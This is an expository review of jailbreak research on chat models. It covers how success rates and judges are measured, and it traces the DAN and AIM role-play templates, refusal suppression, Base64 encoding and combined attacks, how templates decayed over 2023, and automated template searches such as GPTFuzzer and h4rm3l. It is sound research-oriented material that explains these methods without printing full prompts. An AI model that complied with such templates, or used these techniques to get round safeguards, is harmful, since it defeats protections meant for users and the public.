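# Jailbreaks found by trial and error: templates, fuzzing, encodings and other languages, and how long they last

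## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Jailbreaks for chatbots began to spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many required no special knowledge. People made a forbidden request part of a role-play, put it into a cipher, spelled out its key word in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), translated it into Zulu, or reworded it until the model answered. Developers have been blocking these methods ever since, while users have continued to find new ones.

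### How a chat model comes to refuse

Language models learn to refuse requests late in their training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for making a poison, and nothing in pretraining teaches it to decline. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, then train it towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and it typically uses the same two techniques, as Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. The model therefore learns a tendency to decline requests that resemble those in its refusal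 training, rather than a list of banned topics to check requests against.

Whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model treats as more trustworthy than anything the user types. A company might use one to limit a chatbot to questions about the company's products.

Many hosted services then put further defences around the model. The most important here is the safeguard classifier, a separate model or detector that screens requests, answers or the model's internal signals and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists several layers on top of the training: classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses access controls and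 offline monitoring. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can switch off all these defences, and the developer cannot patch that copy, as the UK's AI Security Institute points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

It therefore matters which layers an attack got past. OpenAI runs its own jailbreak evaluation on the model without the full production safeguards, so the score describes only one layer of the service. Anthropic drew the same distinction in June 2026 when a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards, and that the outputs that really came from Fable 5 contained only general, public information.

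### Kinds of attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request P, which the model would refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′ instead. The paper's running example of P is a mild one, asking which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign.

P′ may be a one-off text, but it often comes from a template, a fixed text with a slot for any request. For example, a template might describe a scene in which one retired road worker explains to another whatever is in the slot. An encoding rewrites the request itself in another form. In Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, the stop-sign question looks like gibberish to a person, but a large model can read it.

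These are all black-box attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradient attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) need access to the model's internals to compute which changes to a string of characters will make the model more likely to comply. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking in that the attacker is usually a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output to turn the model away from what its user asked for.

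A static attack is prepared before the first message is sent and does not change in response to the target's answers, while an adaptive attack is revised repeatedly in light of them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count an attack as static even if a language model wrote it or it includes a scripted follow-up message, provided that nobody revised it after seeing the target's replies. They left out adaptive attacks because of the cost. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static ones tend to plateau, so a static test is easier for a model to pass.

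### Attack success rates

Jailbreak success is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), a name used for two different quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of answers that count as successes. The rate per request is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests 100 times each, and 25 of the requests succeed once each while the rest never do. The rate per attempt is 25 in 5,000, or 0.5%, while the rate per request is 25 in 50, or 50%. Most published jailbreak figures are rates per request, although the term "attack success rate" suggests a rate per attempt, a mismatch that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

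Some short algebra connects the two. Let p be the chance that one attempt works on a given request. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeating a prompt raises the chance of at least one success without making the prompt any better. If a prompt works 1% of the time, the probability that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. With 400 tries the figure is 98%, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

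Ignoring the number of tries has misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% against the open-weight model Llama 2 13B and GCG scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had generated 392 answers to each request and submitted the best one for judging, while GCG had generated only one. In a second check, they sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, using a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of them on that model. Some of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful, which inflates both numbers. A jailbreak that takes 50 tries should succeed more often than sending the plain request 50 times,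 but few studies had checked this.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays constant. If the operator sets a model to give its most likely answer every time, it will tend to repeat the same refusal, and a hundred attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so p should rise with successive attempts. On a service that checks for suspicious patterns across conversations, a long run of failures may get the attacker noticed, and p may drop to zero.

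An average success rate can also mislead, even when every attempt is independent. For example, 100 requests might have an average success chance of 1% per try. If each request has exactly that chance, about 63 of them will have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only one request will succeed however many tries are made.

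Real models fall somewhere in between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B. On any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average success rate across requests rose much more slowly, following a power law, because a small fraction of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B had no such requests, and every request succeeded against it within the budget of attempts. Using a published average as p in the formula will therefore tend to overestimate how many requests an attacker can get answered through repeated attempts.

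### Who decides that an attack worked

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success. The crudest judge is a keyword rule, which counts any answer as a success if it lacks stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Some researchers instead train a classifier on answers that people have rated, or give a language model written marking instructions. Under StrongREJECT, a widely used set of these instructions, a refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets one mark from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and another for how convincing it is, and the average is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

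The choice of scoring method can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages (those with little text in the training data) on three small open-weight models. They measured a success rate of 96.0% with a keyword rule and 2.7% with a language model using the StrongREJECT instructions. When they read 50 of one model's answers, 31 merely translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal phrase but gave no help. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used a standard between these two, counting any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Researchers began to dispute in 2024 how much real help the reported successes provide.

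A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries, by the same formula as the attacker's successes. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, independently each time, and scores 50 answers to every request, it will credit about 39.5% of the requests with a success even if none occurred. Researchers seldom publish their judges' error rates, but Timm and colleagues measured theirs against human labels on 600 answers. Their automated judges wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so their counts are probably too low.

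### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak that works on one request may have worked only because of chance wording. Safety teams worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, because causing serious harm usually requires answers to many questions. Teams differ on how many requests a method must work on to count as universal.

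Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, define a universal jailbreak as one that gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. In their test, they applied a stricter standard and reserved the term for methods that answered all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many marking criteria as one from an unprotected model, and a method that answered more than five questions was classed as a "high-risk vulnerability". Anthropic's earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used ten questions. Timm and colleagues require a success rate above 75% in at least one of five domains. AISI defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that "work across a range of malicious requests", without a numerical threshold. Anthropic's draft scale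 for jailbreak severity, also from 2026, has no cut-off and scores breadth by degree.

A method that gets answers to six of eight questions has a majority, and Anthropic counts it as a high-risk vulnerability. It is not universal under the standard that requires all eight, and it also just misses FAR.AI's threshold of more than 75%. These definitions give different counts in real results too. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in an older Anthropic classifier system, and four of those got answers to every question.

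### The prompt, the template and the mechanism

When a developer says it has fixed a jailbreak, it may mean the exact prompt, the template, or the mechanism. The exact prompt is one particular text, including the request. The template is the reusable text around the request. The mechanism is the weakness that makes the template work, and it can remain after any particular wording stops working.

Wei and colleagues proposed two mechanisms that researchers still use to explain jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, in which refusing conflicts with another trained goal, such as following instructions. In one attack, they told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training rewards obeying a harmless instruction about style, and after such an opening a refusal would be very unlikely in the text the model learned from. The attack stopped working when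 they replaced the phrase with "Hello!". The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can handle inputs that its refusal training does not cover. A large model learns Base64 from its pretraining text, but its refusal training probably contained few harmful requests in Base64, so it may understand such a request and answer it.

A developer that learns of a circulating prompt can train the model to refuse it or train a classifier to recognise it. The same template may still work with a new request in it. Even if the developer trains the model against the template, a different story built around the same conflict may still work. Timm and colleagues assumed that providers "patch widely-circulated exact attacks", so they based their test on ideas from public jailbreaks but wrote new versions. Their 67 components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, too many for any developer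 to patch one at a time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when an attacker combines them.

A fix can also block harmful output without changing the mechanism that makes the jailbreak work. An output classifier that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent will block them whatever template produced them, but the template may still work for subjects the classifier does not cover.

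Checking whether a jailbreak still works takes different evidence for an exact prompt, a template and a mechanism. To check an exact prompt, a tester sends it again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports regression testing of this sort, against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. To check a template, a tester puts new requests into it. A mechanism is harder to check, partly because it is an explanation and may be wrong. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer (work on a second model after succeeding on a first) more reliably between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways internally, and they suspect a flaw in those representations that goes deeper than gaps in refusal training. Even with the right explanation, a tester has to invent new attacks that use the weakness. If they all fail, the weakness may be gone, or the tester may not have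 found the right attack.

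## Hand-written role-play templates, 2022 to 2023

The most famous early jailbreak began as a post on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in December 2022. Its writer, a 22-year-old engineering student who gave his name only as Walker, had seen other users making "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted a neutral character that just ignored ChatGPT's restrictions, and he called it DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Getahun (2023) reports in *Breaking ChatGPT* that Walker needed about an hour and a half of testing to write the prompt.

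Within days some users found that ChatGPT was refusing again, even when they reminded it to stay in character. They suspected that OpenAI had stepped in. The company was updating the model weekly at the time but declined to comment on DAN, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023 they had noticed that asking the model to "pretend" was no longer enough. A user called SessionGloomy then created DAN 5.0, which went viral. It added a game in which the model started with 35 points, lost some whenever it broke character, and would "cease to exist" at zero.

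Users searched adaptively but posted static templates. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat to collect these templates from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors could try them, add their own and vote on how well they worked, as described in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023). In April 2023, AIM ("always intelligent and Machiavellian") ranked second in the site's votes. Researchers used the votes to choose which templates to test, so AIM appears in several studies from this period, and also in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

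### How the scripts were built

DAN and AIM share three parts: a persona, rules against refusing, and a fixed answer format. DAN is an AI that has escaped its usual rules, and AIM is an amoral chatbot in a made-up story. The rules against refusing typically tell the model never to say that it cannot do something, to leave out warnings and to stay in character. AIM's answers must open with the character's name, and many versions of DAN ask for two labelled answers, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN. If asked about tools for cutting down a stop sign, the model might decline under the ChatGPT label and list the tools under the DAN label.

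Each part makes a refusal less likely. Playing a character is a harmless task that the model has learned to do when asked. The rules steer the model away from the phrases it normally uses to begin a refusal. Once it has written the character's name, the most likely continuation is whatever that character would say. Many DAN scripts also told the model to invent an answer if it had none, so an answer that looked like a successful jailbreak could be made up.

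Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, classified 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, allowing each to fall into more than one category. They found some form of pretence in 97% of the prompts. About 18% claimed special privileges, such as by announcing a "developer mode", and 6% disguised the question as another task, such as translation or continuing a text. The team then tested every template with 40 questions, five times each, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4.

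Ten of those questions were about political campaigning and government decisions, and the models answered them without any jailbreak. On the other 30, the templates succeeded in 83% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% on GPT-4. Like all the rates from 2023, these are for models that developers have long since replaced.

Liu and colleagues counted 93 successes in 200 attempts for DAN 5.0, 196 for DAN 7.0 and 200 for DAN 9.0, which appeared in March 2023. Fifty of each 200 attempts used questions that needed no jailbreak, so DAN 5.0 worked on 43 of the 150 that did. The team attributes the differences between versions to OpenAI having begun to block the older ones. That is plausible given what users were reporting, but DAN 9.0 may also have been a better script from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required also testing DAN 5.0 on the model from early February.

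### What circulated, and for how long

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest survey of these prompts, *Do Anything Now*. They collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and added two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own "jailbreak" tags and checked the results by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt.

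Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Until August 2023 most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from websites, mainly FlowGPT. Some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

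Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts, measuring similarity by the number of character edits needed to turn one into another. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted an average of 42 days between the first posting and the last. The 11 larger families averaged 208 days. The original DAN and its close variants lasted 276 days, from January to October 2023, and a family whose most distinctive words include "aim" and "niccolo" lasted 271. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants while the rest disappear. Some of the gap is probably because families with more postings will usually have a longer time between the first and the last.

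To see which prompts worked, the team took five from each large family and combined them with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They sent each combination to each of six models five times. A small language model that agreed with human labels about 90% of the time judged the answers. On GPT-3.5, the 55 prompts succeeded on an average of 68.5% of attempts, and the best succeeded on 99.8%. GPT-4 did no better, with the same average and a highest rate of 99.9%.

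The averages again combine very different kinds of questions. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions, including nearly all of those on political lobbying. Some jailbreaks lowered the rate for lobbying because the model stayed in its persona and replied that writing campaign emails was not its job. Jailbreaks made far more difference on questions about illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with the average one and 100% with the best.

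A jailbreak prompt's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. Of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller families, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and a developer who blocked only the famous prompts would have missed them.

Five prompts scored above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Shen and colleagues tested them on the March 2023 versions of both models, which OpenAI had kept available, so the result doesn't show that the earliest prompt kept working as ChatGPT was updated. It might have been useless on the version of ChatGPT then in use for much of that time.

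### Wei and colleagues' explanation

Wei and colleagues set out to explain why such prompts work and to use the explanation to build new ones. They derived the cheerful opening phrase and "refusal suppression" from one of their two mechanisms, competing objectives. Refusal suppression keeps the rules of a script like DAN but drops the persona. The user asks about the stop sign but forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "unfortunately". The other mechanism, mismatched generalisation, covers Base64 and much simpler changes, such as writing "pilfer" for "steal" or putting the question in the middle of an essay about flowers.

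In April and May 2023, the researchers tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The methods included a plain control and four scripts from Jailbreak Chat. The 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had already used examples like these in training. The researchers labelled every answer by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

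| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 75% | 0% |
| Demanded opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| The last three combined | 56% | 66% |
| The same, plus style rules and a website format | 94% | 81% |

The simple attacks mostly failed, while the combinations did very well. On Claude, the opening phrase, refusal suppression and Base64 used separately succeeded on at most 17 different requests, even if no two worked on the same one. Combined in a single prompt, they succeeded on 21. The combination therefore worked on at least four requests where each attack failed alone, an effect that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* later set out to test. On GPT-4, the three attacks used separately could have succeeded on more requests than the combination did, so the totals don't establish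 whether the same effect occurred.

For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the methods worked on each model. Wei and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, though it amounts to trying a fixed list of methods until one works. The strongest combinations also remained effective on 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. The best of these combinations succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

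### How well the theory holds up

If the theory is right, changing the part of a prompt that creates the conflict should remove the effect, and it largely did. Replacing the cheerful opening with "Hello!" reduced the success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules on refusing, so that the model was told to consider apologising, reduced it from 25% to zero. The theory also implies that an encoding can work only on a model able to read it. The Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand Base64.

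Claude's results are also consistent with this. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and the AIM template failed on every request. Claude even refused a harmless question about unicorns when it was wrapped in the template. But the training did not protect the model against Base64 or combination attacks.

The line between the two mechanisms is blurry, though. Wei and colleagues class rules about an answer's style as competing objectives, but unusual output formats such as JSON (a standard layout for data) as mismatched generalisation. A demand for an answer in JSON could be either. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stretches the terms further by giving a harmful request posing as an educational one as an example of competing objectives. A model might equally well answer such a request because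 it failed to notice the harm, with no conflict between objectives.

The theory also doesn't predict how often an attack should work or how long it should last. For example, it can't be used to derive the finding that demanding a particular opening phrase worked on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, Wei and colleagues could vary the prompts but not the training that supposedly causes the weakness, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, the *Domain-Based Taxonomy* still called the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood".

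Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. For competing objectives, their argument rests on what training rewards. They point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose training method GPT-4 drew. Roughly, that method maximises

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text).

The reward represents people's preferences, including their preference for safe answers, and β and γ set the weights of the other two terms. If a prompt makes a refusal very unlikely under the starting model, learning to refuse it moves the new model away from the starting model, which the second term penalises. Making the model bigger doesn't remove this trade-off.

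They expected scale to make mismatched generalisation worse, because each new ability is another way to phrase a request that refusal training may not have covered. GPT-4 could read Base64 but struggled with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and they guessed that its successor might read ROT13 too.

Their own data give this argument mixed support. The AIM role-play script worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, and another script's success rate fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 had also had extensive safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of model size. The argument is a sound case against relying on scale alone, but it doesn't show that a larger model with better refusal training must be easier to jailbreak.

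### The same scripts on later models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) contains the first dated comparison. They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and sent them, both plain and inside the AIM template, to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June.

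GPT-4 had become stricter in general, answering 5% of the plain questions in June, down from 21% in March. But the gain from using AIM also shrank, from 57 percentage points to 26, so the script itself had become less effective.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against AIM or similar scripts. Chen and colleagues' other results suggest that GPT-4 may instead have become worse at following instructions of any kind, including those in AIM. When they told it not to say "sorry" or mention being an AI, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. However, they ran that test on the same sensitive questions, and a model that refuses more will say "sorry" more, so the drop partly reflects more refusals rather than worse instruction-following. Their largest drop, from 99.5% to 0.5% on an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets, was largely because the June version capitalised the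 answer.

Tests on two dates can show that a script worked less well on one model after an update, but not when the change happened, whether it lasted or what caused it. Anyone who stopped testing GPT-3.5 in June would have concluded that OpenAI had done nothing to block AIM on that model. Shen and colleagues ran their 55 prompts on a third version, from November 2023, and by then the average success rate had fallen sharply. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested another set of hand-written jailbreaks on the same three versions and found a gentler decline.

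| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM on GPT-4 (Chen and colleagues) | 78% | 31% | not tested |
| AIM on GPT-3.5 (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 96% | not tested |
| 55 prompts on GPT-3.5, average (Shen and colleagues) | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best of the 55 on GPT-3.5 (Shen and colleagues) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Hand-written prompts on GPT-3.5 (*All in How You Ask for It*) | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |

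The November figures of 10.3% and 51.3% are for the same model, but the studies used different prompts and requests. There is therefore no single rate at which hand-written jailbreaks became less effective in 2023.

Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the templates themselves. Plain questions succeeded about 41% of the time in both March and November, so the model had not become more cautious overall. But it refused even "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the researchers put that question into the failed templates.

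The researchers then tried rewording the blocked prompts. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%, and random typos in 5% of the words raised it to 38.8%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a prompt's old score. OpenAI had blocked the exact texts, but lightly altered copies still worked on the same model.

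## Automated search for templates, from 2023

Changing a blocked template by hand until it works again takes time and patience. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this automatically. The paper starts from a role-play template that worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but failed on the June version. With some text added at the front, it worked on both. The program, GPTFuzzer, makes changes like this thousands of times and keeps the ones that work. The method comes from software testing, where it is called fuzzing.

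A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and watching for crashes. The technique dates from 1990. Fuzzers such as AFL start with a pool of valid inputs, called seeds. AFL picks a seed, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, AFL adds it to the pool, so later changes build on earlier discoveries. A language model doesn't crash, and an outsider can't see what happens inside it, so GPTFuzzer instead checks whether the model answered the question.

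### How GPTFuzzer works

The starting pool held 77 templates from the Jailbreak Chat collection that Liu and colleagues had classified, mostly DAN-type role play. GPTFuzzer repeats five steps until it runs out of queries:

1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have ChatGPT write a new template based on it.
3. Put a question in the slot and send the result to the target model.
4. Have a judge model decide whether the answer is a jailbreak.
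5. Add the new template to the pool if it worked, and discard it if it didn't.

For the second step, the program picks one of five operators. "Generate" asks for a template in the same style with a different story, "crossover" blends two templates, "expand" adds material at the front, "shorten" condenses the template, and "rephrase" rewords every sentence. ChatGPT makes these changes and keeps the text readable, whereas AFL's changes to raw data would turn English into nonsense. With its randomness turned up, ChatGPT also gives a different result each time.

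The judge is RoBERTa, a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on 7,700 ChatGPT answers they had labelled by hand. An answer with prohibited content counted as a success even if it came with warnings. On answers not used in training, RoBERTa matched the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 71% for a keyword rule. It took 37 seconds to mark 1,540 answers, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half.

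### Choosing which template to change

Some templates are much better starting points than others, but the program can only find out which by trying them. If it always picks the template with the best record, it may never discover a better one. A standard rule for this trade-off, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each template a score and picks the highest:

score = r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

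Here r is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, and N is the total number of rounds. The first term favours templates with a good record. The second term is larger for templates the program has chosen less often, and the constant c sets its weight.

Take three templates after 20 rounds, with invented numbers:

| Template | Times chosen | Successes | r | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.5 |
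|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

With c = 1 the program picks C, which has never worked, because two tries are too few to judge it. With c = 0.5 it picks A. Suppose c is 1, and the program rephrases C and inserts the question about cutting down a stop sign. If the model refuses, C's score falls to 1.23 and the program picks B next, with 1.27. If the model answers, the program adds the new version of C to the pool. That version has no tries yet, so it scores 2.47 and goes next.

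Yu and colleagues found that this rule tended to get stuck on the descendants of one early success. They turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which arranges the templates as a family tree, with each new template attached to the one it came from. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score until it reaches a template with no children. But the standard version never chooses a template that already has children, however good that template is, and it can still spend too much time on one family.

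They made two changes and named the result MCTS-Explore. At each step down the tree, the search has a small chance of stopping and using the template it has reached. The reward for a success also shrinks as the path gets longer, down to a fixed minimum. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the work, sets the chance of stopping at 10%, the penalty at 0.1 per step and the minimum at 0.2. A success worth 1 therefore earns 0.5 on a path of length five and 0.2 on a path of length nine.

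### What the fuzzers achieved

On GPT-3.5, the best original template worked on 99 of 100 questions, which left little to improve. The open-weight model Llama 2 7B was harder to jailbreak. The best template worked on 20 questions, and for 46 questions, none of the 77 templates worked.

Yu and colleagues ran two experiments on Llama 2, each with four different starting pools. In the first, GPTFuzzer could use up to 500 queries on each of the 46 resistant questions. In the second, it tried every new template on all 100 questions, so its limit of 50,000 queries allowed 500 new templates.

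| Starting pool | Resistant questions answered, of 46 | Average queries | Best new template, 100 questions | Best five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good starting templates made a very large difference when queries were limited. With the five best templates, GPTFuzzer needed an average of 22 queries per question. With ineffective ones, it needed 359 and still failed on more than half the questions. In the longer search, the starting pool hardly mattered, because even templates that had never worked on Llama 2 could be changed into ones that did.

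The 60% in the table is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from about 500 new templates, measured on the same questions that guided the search. The 20% for human-written templates is the best of 77.

The judge is another source of doubt, because it marked 2.7% of the failures in its validation set as successes, and such mistakes add up over 500 queries. The rate must have been lower in practice, since 25 questions used all 500 queries without a recorded success. But some of the successes that took hundreds of queries may be mistakes by the judge.

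LLM-Fuzzer had a harder starting point, because none of the 77 templates could get Llama 2 7B or the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to answer any of its 100 questions. Over five runs, the fuzzer averaged 97 successful questions with GPT-3.5 and 90 with Llama 2, using about 225 and 345 queries per question, respectively. Each success cost around five or six US cents.

Yu and colleagues also changed parts of the program to see which mattered. On Llama 2, the best template from MCTS-Explore worked on 58% of questions, compared with 50% for standard tree search, 54% for UCB and 34% for choosing templates at random. Removing any one of the five operators lowered the success rate by two to six percentage points. Results varied by about three points from run to run, so it is hard to be sure that "shorten" and "rephrase" helped.

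The better evidence that GPTFuzzer had found good templates is that they also worked on new questions and other models. The 2023 study searched against three models at once and kept a template only if it worked at least once on each. The researchers then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions, including on models not used in the search. At least one of the five worked on about 90% of the questions with Claude 2, 95% with Google's PaLM 2 and just over 60% with GPT-4. The best human-written templates came second on the commercial models. Having ChatGPT reword a human-written template without feedback from the target did no better than leaving it unchanged, so the improvement came from keeping successful templates and building on them. When LLM-Fuzzer repeated the test in 2024, its templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, then a very recent model.

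Yu and colleagues say that GPTFuzzer's templates often share expressions or structures with the seeds, the human-written templates it started with, and that finding new patterns of attack this way is hard. The program is good at getting round a block on a particular template, but it mostly reuses the mechanism that the seeds' writers had already found.

### h4rm3l: attacks as small programs

In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) searched instead over attacks written as short programs. Each step of a program takes in a text and returns a changed text. One step might convert the request to Base64, and another might put its input into a role-play scene. If x is the stop-sign question, f is the first step and g is the second, then the attack is g(f(x)). The program contains no particular request, so it can be tested on any request.

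The search starts from a pool of 22 published attacks, including AIM, rewritten in this form. In each round, a language model sees 15 example programs and writes 20 new ones. The researchers test each new program on five harmful requests and add it to the pool if it scores above the pool's average.

To choose the 15 examples, the best-performing version of the search draws a random weight for each program in the pool from the distribution

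Beta(λts, λt(1 − s)),

where s is the program's success rate, t is the number of the round and λ is a constant. The average of this distribution is s, and its variance is s(1 − s)/(λt + 1). In early rounds the weights are widely scattered, so a weak program may well be chosen. As t grows, they settle close to the success rates and the strong programs dominate. This is the same trade-off that GPTFuzzer's rule handles, with chance in place of a bonus for little-tried templates.

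The 20 best programs averaged over 80% success against GPT-4o by the tenth round. But these scores came from only five requests, and among 200 programs that each work half the time, about six would succeed on all five by luck. Doumbouya and colleagues therefore retested the ten best programs for each model on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama 3 70B, 88% on GPT-3.5 and 74% on Llama 3 8B. The GPT-4o rate was 50 percentage points above the best of the published attacks. These figures are rough because the automatic judge agreed with the human consensus on only 78% of a sample of answers.

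The Claude results are not comparable because Anthropic noticed the stream of harmful content and put extra filters on the researchers' account. Some attacks on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had worked every time during the search, but in the retest the best attack scored 82% on Haiku and 44% on Sonnet. A search that needs thousands of queries gives the provider plenty of time to notice it, a risk Yu and colleagues had also pointed out.

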